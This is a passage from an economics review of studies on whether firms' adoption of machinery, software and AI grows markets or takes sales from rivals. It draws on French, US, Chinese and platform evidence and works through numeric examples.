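*Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) examined French manufacturers' investment in industrial machinery of all kinds between 1995 and 2017. Firms that invested heavily sold more, hired more and cut their export prices, and their French competitors lost jobs. Even so, total sales and employment rose in the industries that invested more.

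Aghion and colleagues relied on firms' tendency to stay with the same foreign machine suppliers, so that they would not credit machines with growth that was already under way. Suppose German makers of one type of machine become more competitive, as shown by their growing sales to other European countries. French firms that already bought from them then get better or cheaper machines than French firms with other suppliers, for reasons unrelated to demand for the French firms' own products.

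By these estimates, 10 percent more machinery raised a firm's sales and employment by about 3.7 percent each. At the industry level, the same increase raised sales by 8 to 10 percent and employment by about 9 percent. The industry effects look larger than the firm effects, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equal.

The industry gains depended on foreign competition. In industries with above-average exposure to imports, a 10 percent larger increase in machinery between 1996 and 2017 was associated with 5.1 percent more sales. In less exposed industries the figure was 1.9 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. At the level of individual firms, sales rose with investment by similar amounts in both groups. The likely explanation is that investing firms took customers from competitors in both groups, but in the exposed industries many of those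 competitors were foreign, so their losses don't appear in French statistics. These sales would count as market growth if the market includes only French producers, but as a gain in market share if it also includes foreign ones.

Prices support this reading. Aghion and colleagues' estimates imply that a 1 percent fall in a French industry's prices raised the quantity it sold by roughly 5 to 6 percent. Customers respond about that strongly when they choose between similar goods from different countries. The response is closer to 1 percent when they choose between the products of different domestic industries, so a price cut in that case would leave an industry's revenue almost unchanged.

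### Why the studies disagree

Import competition can explain part of the disagreement over industry totals. Aghion and colleagues suggest that robots reduced employment in the United States because American firms sell mostly in a large home market, where they take customers from one another. Acemoglu and colleagues did not divide French industries by exposure to imports, so their results don't show whether the same pattern holds for robots in France.

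The measure of adoption also differs. Aghion and colleagues cite research that found robots account for less than 0.3 percent of equipment spending. Their main measure covers nearly every machine on a factory floor, and a typical machine may replace fewer workers than a robot does. This difference matters less for individual firms, since Aghion and colleagues also found that employment grew at firms that imported robots.

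The two French studies also cover different firms. Acemoglu and colleagues included only manufacturers that were active throughout the five years, which excluded start-ups and closures. Aghion and colleagues included both in their industry totals. When they restricted the analysis to firms that existed throughout, the employment gain from 10 percent more machinery dropped from about 9 percent to between 5 and 6 percent. New firms therefore account for a sizeable part of the growth that Aghion and colleagues found, a part that Acemoglu and colleagues could not have measured.

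How firms use a technology may matter as much as how researchers measure it. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, studied a Finnish subsidy programme that led manufacturers to invest sharply more in advanced technology. Employment rose and the mix of skills stayed the same. Firms mainly used the technology to make new types of output rather than to replace workers. A policy brief based on the paper suggests one reason is that many Finnish manufacturers specialise in flexible production of high-value goods.

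Distinctive new products tend to expand a market, but higher employment at the subsidised firms does not show whether they did that or took customers from rivals. A Finnish machine maker with a new product, for example, could have won its orders from a German or Swedish competitor.

### Separating rivalry from shared knowledge

One firm's innovation can help other firms as well as hurt them. A competitor's research may take customers from a company, but the company may also learn from it. A study that measured only the combined effect could find no effect, even if both the benefit and the harm were large.

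*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguished the two effects by measuring separately how close firms are in technology and in the products they sell. IBM and Intel, for instance, patented in similar technologies but sold largely different products, while IBM and Apple overlapped in both.

Closeness in technology measures how similarly two firms' patents are spread across technical fields. For each pair of firms, the researchers multiplied the two firms' shares of patents in every field, added up the results, and scaled the total so that identical patterns score 1 and patterns with no overlap score 0. Suppose a carmaker has 60 percent of its patents in engines and 40 percent in sensors, and a thermostat maker has all of its patents in sensors. Their closeness is 0.4 divided by the square root of 0.6² + 0.4², or about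 0.55. Closeness in products uses the same formula with shares of sales across industries, and it is zero for these two firms because they sell in different industries.

Each firm then has two pools of other firms' accumulated research, a knowledge pool and a rivalry pool. If the thermostat maker has accumulated $100 million of research, it adds about $55 million to the carmaker's knowledge pool and nothing to the carmaker's rivalry pool. A second carmaker with as much research, but patents only in batteries, adds nothing to the first carmaker's knowledge pool and $100 million to its rivalry pool.

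Knowledge from other firms should raise a company's patenting, productivity and stock-market value. Research by its product rivals should lower its market value, because investors expect the company to lose business, but should not directly make it less inventive or productive. The results for listed US companies in the 1980s and 1990s broadly fit these predictions. To test whether the research caused these effects, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

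By one estimate, an extra dollar of accumulated research returned about 21 cents a year to the firm that paid for it and about 55 cents to society. The private return includes profit on sales taken from rivals, while the social return excludes that profit and adds the productivity gains of other firms that use the knowledge. Firms did take business from rivals, but the benefits of shared knowledge were larger. Smaller firms' research had lower social returns because they tended to work in technical niches where fewer others could use their discoveries.

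These returns come from research. A company that buys a finished AI tool probably creates less knowledge for others to use, so the returns may not apply to it. The method could still help researchers study AI if they had data on which firms compete and which learn from one another.

### Information technology and firm size

Studies of information technology address more directly why large firms might gain the most. Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, examined software that US companies build for their own use, such as a retailer's system for managing stock. He measured its use by the share of an industry's workers in software jobs. Industries that relied more on it were more concentrated, and their concentration rose faster. Their four largest firms were also bigger and more productive, with higher operating margins. Large firms thus gained both share and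 margin, though not necessarily at smaller firms' expense.

Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, find that larger French firms use more information technology, relative to their other inputs, than smaller firms in the same industry. They argue that the technology helps firms coordinate their operations, which gets harder as they grow. When computers and software get cheaper for everyone, large firms' costs therefore fall by more. In their model, this accounts for part of the rise in market concentration in France since 1990.

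The demand formulas from the previous section show how a small difference in costs could shift market share. Suppose a large firm has 30 percent of a market and spends 4 percent of its costs on information technology, while its smaller rivals spend 2 percent. If the technology's price halves, costs fall by about 2 percent at the large firm and 1 percent at the others. With σ at 5 and fixed markups, the large firm's market share rises by about 2.8 percent, to 30.8 percent. If industry demand is responsive, with η at 2, the smaller firms' sales still rise by 0.1 percent. If η is 0.8, their sales fall by about 1.5 percent. Market concentration rises by the same amount in both cases.

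## Company and industry records: firms that invested in AI

Research on companies' use of AI covers fewer years than research on robots and contains less information about rivals. In the most detailed study, Babina and colleagues compared individual US companies to see which ones grew. They then repeated the comparison for whole industries to test whether those companies had taken sales from competitors, at least from competitors that were also listed on a stock exchange.

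### Counting AI workers

Companies rarely disclose what they spend on AI, so Babina and colleagues counted each company's AI workers. They started with about 180 million US job postings and scored some 15,000 skills by the share of postings requiring each skill that also asked for a core AI skill, such as machine learning or computer vision. TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, scored 0.9, while Microsoft Office scored 0.003. The researchers then searched for the 67 highest-scoring terms in a database of résumés that covered about 64 percent of the US workforce in 2018. They counted someone as an AI worker if one of the terms appeared in the person's job title, job description, or recent patents, publications or awards.

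A company's AI investment here means the change in AI workers' share of its US staff between 2010 and 2018. In 2018, that share was only 0.29 percent across listed companies. The median company had no increase, while a company at the 90th percentile added 0.35 percentage points and one at the 99th added 2.22. The results therefore mostly reflect how a minority of heavy investors differed from other companies.

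The main sample leaves out the technology sector because the researchers wanted to study companies that use AI rather than companies that invent it. Of 1,993 companies with enough résumés, 1,472 still reported sales and employees in 2018, and 1,052 of those had all the other data the comparison needed. The roughly one-quarter that no longer reported sales and employees in 2018 may include rivals that failed or were sold, and the company-level comparison misses their losses.

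### How much faster they grew

Babina and colleagues compared companies in the same broad sector, adjusting for initial size, age, cash holdings and local labour markets. They report results for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment, which is a typical difference between companies.

| Outcome, 2010–2018 | Additional growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 19.5% | 6% to 33% |
| Employment | 18.1% | 1% to 35% |
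| Market value | 22.3% | 5% to 39% |

These figures are changes in logarithms, so the exact increases are slightly larger (21.5 percent for sales). The extra sales growth averages about 2 percent a year over eight years. The quarter of companies that invested most in AI increased their sales by 31 percent more than the rest.

The gains depended on company size. The researchers divided each sector's companies into thirds by initial employment. The same increase in AI investment went with no extra sales growth in the smallest third, 18 percent in the middle third and 20 percent in the largest. The difference between 18 and 20 percent is well within the margin of error, so only the smallest third clearly differs from the others. Leaving out the largest 5 percent of companies made little difference to the overall result, so a few very large companies do not account for it.

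Companies that were already larger or had more cash also invested more in AI. If AI then helped them grow, their size and AI investment would have reinforced each other.

### Did AI cause the growth?

Companies that invested more in AI in a given year had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their sales pulled ahead only two to three years later. This timing is evidence against the explanation that companies already expanding were hiring AI specialists along with everyone else. The result also held after adjustment for investment in robots, other information technology and ordinary data analysis.

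They also used an instrument, meaning something that affects a company's AI investment but should not affect its growth in any other way. Their instrument was where a company's scientists and engineers had gone to university. Some universities, such as Carnegie Mellon, were strong in AI research long before businesses took much interest in it. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of new graduates going into AI jobs tripled at these universities, to about 1.5 percent, and stayed below 0.5 percent elsewhere. Companies tend to keep recruiting from the same universities, so a manufacturer whose engineers in 2010 happened to have attended a university strong in AI could hire AI graduates more easily a few years later, for reasons unrelated to demand for its products.

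With all adjustments included, each additional standard deviation of AI investment that came from these university ties raised sales by about 32 percent, employment by 33 percent and market value by 36 percent. The sales estimate ranges from roughly 2 to 61 percent, which supports the view that AI caused some growth but leaves the amount very uncertain. Part of the apparent effect may have come from location, since the sales estimate was 47 percent before the researchers adjusted for each company's state.

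University ties help separate the effect of AI from the effect of already being successful, but, like random assignment, they do not remove the effect of competition.

Capture should make AI's measured benefit larger when researchers compare companies only with their direct competitors. In case B of the two-firm example (pure capture), the gap is 20 units between the adopter and its rival, but 10 units between the adopter and a firm in an unrelated industry. In case A (pure expansion), both gaps are 10. In another check, Babina and colleagues narrowed their comparison from broad sectors to detailed industries, and the estimate stayed about the same. This is mild evidence against widespread capture among listed rivals. However, the narrower comparison is less precise, and the broad estimate may have been too high if fast-growing industries also hired more AI staff.

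### New products but no wider margins

Companies that invested more in AI also developed more new products. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with about 13 percent more trademarks, which companies register when a product is ready to sell, and nearly a quarter more product patents. It was not associated with more patents on production processes.

New products can expand a market or take sales from rivals. AI helped Moderna produce the first dose of its COVID-19 vaccine in 65 days, and the vaccine met a need that no existing product could. JPMorgan's AI-driven trading platform makes trades faster and cheaper, which could persuade clients to trade more but could also draw orders from other banks. In the earlier model of a new product, with an elasticity of substitution of 5 and an industry demand elasticity of 2, about half of the product's revenue came from rivals.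 Evidence that AI leads to new products therefore doesn't show that most of their sales are new to the market.

The companies did not become measurably more efficient. Their production costs and operating expenses rose by 18 to 19 percent, almost as much as their sales. Sales per worker rose by 1.3 percent, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and Babina and colleagues found no change in markups. So in these years, companies apparently gained from AI by selling more rather than by earning more on each sale.

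European studies give a different picture of productivity. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found that AI raised output per worker at European firms, mostly at medium-sized and large ones. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares changes at Italian firms that adopted AI with changes at firms that did not, and reports higher profitability and labour productivity among the adopters. The adopters also expected to raise their prices by less than the other firms expected to raise theirs. If they followed through, some of their savings would have reached customers, as in the earlier models of a firm that cuts its costs.

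Some of AI adopters' productivity advantage probably comes from factors other than AI. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026), which studied firms in 15 OECD countries, found that workers' skills and firms' existing digital technology help explain the advantage.

### What happened to industry totals

If AI only moved customers between listed companies, an industry's total sales would not change. Babina and colleagues tested this in 275 narrowly defined industries outside the technology sector. They added up the sales of every listed company in each industry, including those that entered or left between 2010 and 2018, and compared industries with larger increases in AI staff to those with smaller increases.

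| Industry outcome, 2010–2018 | Change with one standard deviation more AI investment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | +17.3% | 5.0 |
| Total employment | +20.1% | 6.7 |
| HHI (0 to 10,000 scale) | +120 points | 70 |
| Largest firm's share of sales | +1.4 percentage points | 0.7 |

The increase in total sales is clearly different from zero. The increases in concentration are less certain and, with all adjustments included, are significant only at the 10 percent level.

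These estimates imply that an industry's largest company can gain market share while its listed rivals' combined sales also grow. Suppose the largest company has 30 percent of an industry with $1,000 million in sales. If the industry's sales grow by 17.3 percent and the leader's share rises to 31.4 percent, the leader's sales grow by 23 percent, from $300 million to about $368 million. The other companies' combined sales grow by 15 percent, from $700 million to about $805 million. Some individual rivals could still have lost sales, since the 15 percent is an average that includes other companies investing in AI.

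Babina and colleagues conclude that business stealing within industries is unlikely to outweigh the growth of the companies that invest in AI. But they caution that industries with more AI investment may have differed in other ways, so AI did not necessarily cause the industry growth. An industry with booming demand might have had more money to spend on AI staff.

Their data also can't show sales that one industry took from another. Each company counts toward only one industry, even if it sells in several, but the researchers think this matters little because most listed companies do the large majority of their business in their main industry.

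### Why the two percentages can't be subtracted

Companies gained 19.5 percent and industries gained 17.3 percent. The difference of 2.2 points, or about 11 percent of the company gain, is not a valid estimate of the part taken from rivals, for several reasons.

The two percentages refer to different amounts of AI, one based on a typical difference between companies and the other on a typical difference between industries. If the typical difference between companies is 0.5 percentage points of the workforce, a company's sales rise by 39 percent for each additional point of AI staff. The published percentages would be the same whether the typical difference between industries was 0.25 points or a full point, but they would imply different things. At 0.25 points, industry sales rise by 69 percent per point, and companies appear to benefit from their competitors' AI. At a full point, industry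 sales rise by 17 percent per point, and more than half of each company's gain appears to be sales taken from rivals.

The company figure can include the losses of companies that invested less, as the 20-unit gap in case B does, so converting both results to the same units would not solve the problem. Subtracting case B's zero market growth from that gap would suggest that the adopter took 20 units from its rival, when it took 10.

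The two results also cover different companies. The industry totals include companies that entered or left the stock market, while the company comparison includes only those present throughout. A better approach would measure how a company's sales change as its direct competitors invest more in AI, as the studies of French and Spanish robot adopters did for robots.

### Did listed companies take sales from private ones?

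If a listed retailer grew at the expense of family-owned shops, Compustat data would not show the shops' losses. Babina and colleagues therefore repeated the industry test for 2012 to 2017 with Economic Census data, which include private companies.

Industries with more AI investment still had significantly higher growth in sales and employment, but the increases were smaller than among listed companies. The rise in the HHI was larger, and the four largest firms' combined share also rose significantly. Listed companies taking sales from private ones could explain this pattern, but there are at least four other explanations.

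Listed companies' extra growth of 17.3 percent over eight years would have been about 11 percent over five years at the same pace.

Including private companies also dilutes the industry's total growth. Suppose listed companies make half of an industry's sales and grow by 11 percent. If private companies' sales don't change, the industry grows by about 5.5 percent. If half of the listed companies' gain comes from private companies, the industry grows by about 2.7 percent. The smaller growth in the census is consistent with either case. It does make it less likely that the whole gain came from private companies in the same industry, because then the industry total would not have grown at all.

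Acquisitions could produce the same pattern. If a listed company buys a private competitor with $20 million in sales, listed companies' total sales rise by $20 million, but the industry's total stays the same. Concentration rises because two firms have become one. The added sales are neither market expansion nor capture, because they don't come from new customers or from customers who switched suppliers.

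The researchers did not know how many AI workers private companies had, so they used listed companies' AI investment to represent the whole industry. They advise caution about the census results for this reason. If private companies in an industry invested at a different pace, the figure for the industry's use of AI would be partly wrong, which would tend to make the link between AI and growth look weaker.

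### Sales in other countries

Large companies got some of their growth from abroad. In *Artificial Intelligence, trade, and firm dynamics*, a briefing paper from a British research centre, Gozen, Gunes and Karaca (2025) used Babina and colleagues' data to compare US companies that employed AI specialists with similar companies that did not. They matched the companies on industry, size, age, markup and stock-market valuation. In their preliminary results, the companies with AI specialists had 18.6 percent higher sales, and exporters gained more than companies that sold only at home.

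Small companies mainly gained domestic sales, while large companies mainly gained foreign sales. This difference offers another explanation for the census results. A listed company's accounts include its overseas subsidiaries' sales, while the Economic Census covers business activity in the United States. If AI helped a large American company sell more through a German subsidiary, Compustat would show the growth and the census would not, even if no private American firm had lost a customer. The subsidiary might still have taken those sales from German competitors, but neither source would show their losses unless they were also listed in the United States.

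The similarity between the 18.6 percent figure and Babina and colleagues' 19.5 percent means little, because the two studies share a dataset and measure different things. The first figure compares companies that have AI specialists with those that don't, and the second is for a typical difference in how much AI staffing grew.

The studies' findings on company size also seem to conflict. Gozen and colleagues found that the gains taper off in very large companies and in those that already employ many AI specialists, whereas Babina and colleagues found larger gains in larger companies. But nearly all of the difference in Babina and colleagues' results is between the smallest third of companies and the rest, so the gains could still level off near the top. Gozen and colleagues included technology companies, which may explain any remaining conflict.

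### Did the link with concentration disappear after 2019?

Babina and colleagues' data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Firooz and colleagues compared US industries over two periods, 2010 to 2018 and 2019 to 2025. They also built a model, which predicts that concentration first rises and then falls as AI spreads. For the comparison, they measured AI investment by the share of online job postings in which employers asked for AI skills, adding generative AI terms to the usual list. Their concentration measures come from Compustat. The main analysis covers 88 industries in the first period and 86 in the second, each with at least five listed companies.

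The table converts their estimates into percentages and gives approximate 95 percent ranges in brackets.

| Change with one standard deviation more AI hiring | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | +30% (20 to 41) | +0.6% (−7 to 8) |
| Largest firm's share, percentage points | +8.1 (4.7 to 11.4) | +0.1 (−2.4 to 2.6) |
| Markup | +5.3% (−0.2 to 11.1) | +4.2% (1.2 to 7.4) |

The second-period estimates are precise enough that the researchers would almost certainly have detected it if more AI hiring had still gone with an 8-point increase in the largest firm's share. The decline in this relationship between the two periods is also much too large to be due to chance, if the standard errors are about right. They may be somewhat too small, because the researchers based them on only 13 groups of industries.

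But the results do not rule out a modest link. Babina and colleagues estimated that the largest firm's share rose by 1.4 points in 2010–2018, and an increase of that size is well inside the 2019–2025 range. If their estimate is more reliable than the 8.1 points from job postings, there is no clear evidence of a change between the two periods. It is unclear why the two estimates differ so much, since both use Compustat and similar adjustments.

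One standard deviation of AI hiring also represents a different amount of AI in each period. The share of US job postings that listed AI skills rose from about 0.5 percent in 2010 to more than 2.5 percent in 2025, with faster growth after 2022.

One possible reason for the weaker link is that newer AI helps smaller companies more. Firooz and colleagues cite Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), who found that cheaper computing raised concentration by favouring large companies with a lot of data, while improvements in language models lowered it by helping smaller companies that used less AI.

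Job postings may also have become a worse measure of AI use. A small company that subscribes to a chatbot does not need to advertise for a machine-learning engineer, so the postings miss its adoption. Random errors of this kind push an estimated link toward zero. But they would normally weaken the link with markups too, and that link barely changed.

The markup results need some caution too. Firooz and colleagues calculated the markup from sales and the cost of goods sold, which includes materials and production wages but often excludes research staff and office software. If a company replaces production workers with software that it records as overhead, its measured markup rises even when its total profit does not. The results also conflict with those of Babina and colleagues, who found no change in markups among companies that invested in AI before 2019.

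The weaker link with concentration suggests that large companies pulled ahead of their listed rivals less after 2019. Because these regressions don't include industry sales, they can't show whether AI expanded the companies' markets.

### Using AI and inventing it

Studies of AI can reach different conclusions because they measure different activities. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) reviews the data and distinguishes between inventing AI and using it, between building it in-house and buying it, and between what companies do and what investors believe they do. Résumés mainly identify companies that build their own AI systems, while patents identify those that invent AI. Job postings show which workers companies want, whether or not they hire them.

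Measures that look similar can rank companies differently. Babina and colleagues estimated each company's share of AI workers from résumés and, separately, from job postings. The correlation between the two measures was 0.27 in 2010 and 0.48 in 2018, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their main findings on growth were similar with either measure, so those findings are less likely to come from a flaw in one of the datasets.

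The difference between using and inventing AI matters particularly for profit margins. *Competition in the age of AI* (Calligaris and colleagues, 2026), an OECD study that draws on several sets of company-level data, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted AI other than generative AI. But markups grew faster at companies with more AI patents, especially in information and communication technology, where AI is often the product for sale. Higher earnings at a large software company that sells AI may therefore be a poor guide to what happens at a large retailer or manufacturer that buys it.

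Calligaris and colleagues also found that sales tend to be more concentrated in industries where a few companies account for most AI innovation. One reason could be that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups. As in the example of the private competitor, an acquisition adds to the buyer's sales without necessarily changing what customers buy.

AI adoption has been linked to higher industry concentration in China as well as in the United States. Firooz and colleagues cite Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024) for the finding on China.

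There is much less evidence of this kind on generative AI. Calligaris and colleagues looked at which companies do work that generative AI could affect, not which have adopted it. They saw opportunities for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that already had stronger capabilities.

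## Studies inside single markets: online retail, software and legal services

Studies of listed companies miss most private competitors, and industry totals don't show which firms lost customers. Research on a single market can fill both gaps. An online marketplace records every seller's sales, so researchers can observe sellers that use AI, sellers that don't, and the marketplace's total sales. But these records leave out sales made elsewhere. If a shopper buys a lamp on the marketplace instead of on another website, the records show higher total sales and no loss to any seller, even though a rival elsewhere lost the sale.

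### AI tools for every seller on a Chinese platform

In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024 the tools could write titles and produce images and videos for product listings. From July they could also suggest products and suppliers, compare a seller with its competitors, and help with promotions and customer service. Every seller could use the tools free for a month, then for RMB 99 (about $14) a month.

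The platform's records cover October 2023 to July 2025 and link each seller's AI requests to its monthly orders and sales. The researchers matched sellers that adopted the tools with similar sellers that didn't, then compared how their sales changed. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent and orders by 47.0 percent, which implies that the average order grew by only about 3 percent. An instrumental-variable analysis, the method Babina and colleagues applied to university ties, supported the results.

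Adopters posted more product information, changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order. They gained most where demand was hard to predict and where buyers had trouble finding suitable products.

The smallest sellers had the largest proportional gains, though Barwick and colleagues' model also allowed for the opposite result. In the model, the same tools fill larger gaps at less capable sellers, but well-managed sellers may be better at choosing which AI output to use.

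### Did sales on the platform grow overall?

The 51.6 percent gain could still include sales taken from non-adopters, because adopters compete with the sellers in the comparison group. Suppose adopters start with a fifth of the sales in a product category. If all their added sales are new to the category, they sell 51.6 percent more and other sellers are unaffected. If all their added sales come from non-adopters, adopters sell about 37 percent more and non-adopters about 9 percent less, which produces the same 51.6 percent gap between the two groups.

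To find out whether the market grew, Barwick and colleagues compared whole product categories. Every seller had access to the AI tools, so they had no category without AI to compare against. But AI should help more in categories with greater information frictions, where buyers struggle to judge products or sellers struggle to predict demand. A short listing may be enough to judge a phone cable but not a dress. If AI only moved customers between dress sellers, it would not make total dress sales grow faster than total cable sales.

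In categories where information frictions were greater before AI, existing sellers sold more, and more new sellers and products appeared. Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expands markets rather than merely shifting sales from non-adopters to adopters.

This is better evidence of growth than the matched comparison, because sales that move between sellers in the same category cancel out. But sales can also move between categories. Suppose dresses and cables each start with 100 sales. If dress sales rise to 110 and cable sales stay at 100, the platform gains ten sales. If shoppers with fixed budgets instead buy 105 dresses and 95 cables, the platform gains none, but the difference between the categories is still ten. The test also assumes that the two kinds of category would otherwise have grown at similar rates.

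Even if the platform's total sales grew, some of the growth may have come from other platforms or physical shops. Someone who bought a dress because of a better listing might otherwise have gone without one or bought one in a department store, and the platform would record the same sale in both cases. The arrival of new sellers doesn't prove that the market grew either, since they may have moved from another platform or added this one to their existing business.

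The findings are therefore good evidence that AI did more than shift sales between sellers within each category, but weaker evidence that Chinese consumers bought more goods overall. A category can also grow while sellers that didn't adopt AI lose some sales, so market expansion may not account for all of the 51.6 percent.

### What the platform study implies for large firms

The main estimates cover sellers with annual sales below RMB 5 million (about $700,000). They don't measure what a national retailer or major brand would gain from the same tools, let alone from AI it built itself.

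The study suggests one way large firms could lose their advantage in spreading the fixed cost of AI. The platform paid that cost and charged each seller about $14 a month. It also supplied information from across the whole platform, which a small shop could not have gathered alone. This resembles the adoption channel in the model by Firooz and colleagues, where cheaper adoption lets smaller firms win back market share.

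Large sellers could lose market share without losing any sales. If small sellers have RMB 200 million of a RMB 1,000 million market and all grow by 51.6 percent through new demand, the market grows to about RMB 1,103 million. If large sellers' sales stay at RMB 800 million, their share falls from 80 to 72.5 percent. But the sellers that grow by the largest percentage may not add the most sales. A seller that grows by 60 percent from RMB 100,000 adds RMB 60,000, while one that grows by 30 percent from RMB 4 million adds RMB 1.2 million.

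The platform is also a large firm that invested in AI. When its sellers attract customers from another marketplace, the platform gains share in online retail as a whole. So the same AI system could expand the market from the sellers' point of view and help the platform take business from its rivals. The results are also harder to apply elsewhere because the platform controls both the tools and the marketplace, whereas an independent software supplier would not normally have data on all of a seller's competitors.

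### Experiments on online shoppers

Fang and colleagues could measure the effect of AI on shoppers more cleanly because their platform, a large cross-border retailer, assigned the technology at random. The platform ran seven experiments between September 2023 and June 2024, and the researchers had detailed sales data for five of them. It sells some goods itself and hosts independent sellers, so what each result can show depends partly on which purchases the experiment covered.

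| Use of AI | Change in sales | Purchases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | +16.3% | The platform's own goods |
| Better interpretation of searches | +2.9% | Goods from the platform and independent sellers |
| Added product descriptions | +2.1% | The platform's own goods |
| Personalised phone notifications | +1.6% (not significant) | Goods from the platform and independent sellers |
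| Rewritten titles for Google ads | −4.5% (not significant) | Advertised goods from the platform and independent sellers |

The search experiment gives the best evidence of growth on the platform. It compared spending by about 1.8 million shoppers who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, with or without AI interpreting their queries. Average spending was higher with AI, which would not have happened if AI had only led shoppers from one seller's product to another's at the same price. But the experiment didn't track purchases on other websites, where a shopper who found a suitable coat might otherwise have bought one.

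The chatbot result is larger but harder to interpret. It covers customers who asked about the platform's own goods, so the increase could include purchases they would otherwise have made from independent sellers on the same site. The comparison group received only an automatic message that customer service was unavailable, and the chatbot made no statistically significant difference to sales when compared with human agents, so much of the 16.3 percent increase may come from customers getting any answer at all. When the chatbot answered first and passed unresolved questions to human agents, sales were 11.5 percent higher than with human agents alone, though this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

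The description experiment provides a rough check on whether some products gained sales at others' expense. The platform added AI-written text to the pages of randomly selected goods, many of which had little or no description. Among English-speaking shoppers, spending on goods with short original descriptions rose by 6.5 percent, or about 1.2 cents per shopper, while spending on goods with longer descriptions barely changed. This suggests that the first group's gain did not come from the second, but the margin of error for the second group is about 1.3 cents either way, so a loss as large as the first group's gain is possible. Both groups received AI text, so neither shows what happened to products without it.

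Unlike the others, the experiment with Google ads randomised products instead of shoppers. If a rewritten title had drawn buyers away from another advertised product on the same platform, the comparison would have counted both the gain and the loss. Randomising shoppers avoids much of this problem, since one shopper's purchase usually doesn't prevent another's. The rewritten titles attracted about 10 percent fewer clicks, perhaps because the AI left out words that shoppers search for.

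In the successful experiments, AI mainly raised the proportion of shoppers who bought something. The chatbot, for example, increased that proportion by 21.7 percent, with no significant change in the amount each buyer spent. Customers also didn't return more of what they bought. The extra buyers would otherwise have left the site without buying anything, but they might have bought from another retailer, so what looks like market expansion could be a gain in market share.

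The finding that less experienced customers responded most is similarly ambiguous. Fang and colleagues measured experience by spending and activity on this platform, so some of the customers with little experience may have been new to online shopping, while others may have shopped mostly with a competitor.

Some shoppers may also have bought sooner rather than bought more. The search experiments lasted nine days, the description experiments lasted one week, and the analysis of phone notifications covers a single day. A shopper who bought headphones during one of these periods might otherwise have bought them from the same platform a month later.

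Fang and colleagues estimate the extra sales at about $5 per consumer a year, by adding up the four positive estimates and assuming the effects last. The figure measures the platform's gain, not growth in retail spending. The researchers note that wider adoption across the industry could increase competition and offset that gain. The experiments held prices fixed, so they exclude any effect of pricing algorithms.

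### Software: more products, but not more use

In online retail, AI helped customers find and buy products. In software, AI also makes products much easier to make, and the number of new products has grown faster than customers' use of them.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been less reliable, because many apparent non-adopters might have been using AI privately.

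The effects shrank at each step from writing code to releasing software. Commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, rose by up to 180 percent with the full range of AI tools. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and releases rose by 30 percent. The release figure excludes the most autonomous tools, which can't release software themselves.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. In their model, the output of one stage combines with human effort to produce the output of the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. With their other estimate, that a 1 percent increase in one stage's output initially raises the next stage's by 0.75 percent, the largest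 possible gain at the next stage is

(1 − 0.75)^(0.25/(0.25 − 1)) = 1.59

Even an unlimited supply of code would therefore raise the next stage's output by only 59 percent if human effort there stayed the same. Newer tools can raise this limit by doing some of the later work. Coding agents, for example, already prepare changes for review.

The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser also increased sharply, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But Eastwood reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

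That result rests on a fairly narrow measure. For each month's new apps, Demirer and colleagues added up downloads, or ratings on Apple's store, in the first three months after release. The totals were flat or falling on all three stores. A growing proportion of new apps also found almost no audience. On Apple's store, the proportion with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

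Demirer and colleagues' data are too limited to support their claim that the flat totals rule out market expansion. The totals leave out older apps, which developers may also have improved with AI, and software that companies buy or build for internal use. They also exclude apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, so they are weak evidence about the largest software firms. The data cover little more than a year of widespread use of coding agents, so successful new apps may not have had time to spread.

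### How limited attention creates a contest for share

People have limited time to look for and use apps. If the number of apps grows and that time does not, developers compete for a roughly fixed audience.

Suppose 100 developers each release one app, and the apps share 10,000 downloads equally. Each developer gets 100. One developer then uses AI to release three apps. With 102 apps, each app gets about 98 downloads, so the adopter gets about 294 and every other developer loses about two. If all the developers do the same, there are 300 apps with about 33 downloads each, and every developer is back to 100. The first adopter's gain came entirely from other developers' downloads, even though it had created new products.

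Each developer still has a reason to adopt, because a developer that kept to a single app would get only about 34 downloads. Mankiw and Whinston described the same incentive problem for firms entering a market. The wider choice might help customers find apps that suit them better, but download totals would not measure that benefit.

Low quality could also explain the flat totals. If most of the additional apps are not worth using, they attract no users, so they neither expand the market nor take share from other apps. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell from their data which explanation matters more.

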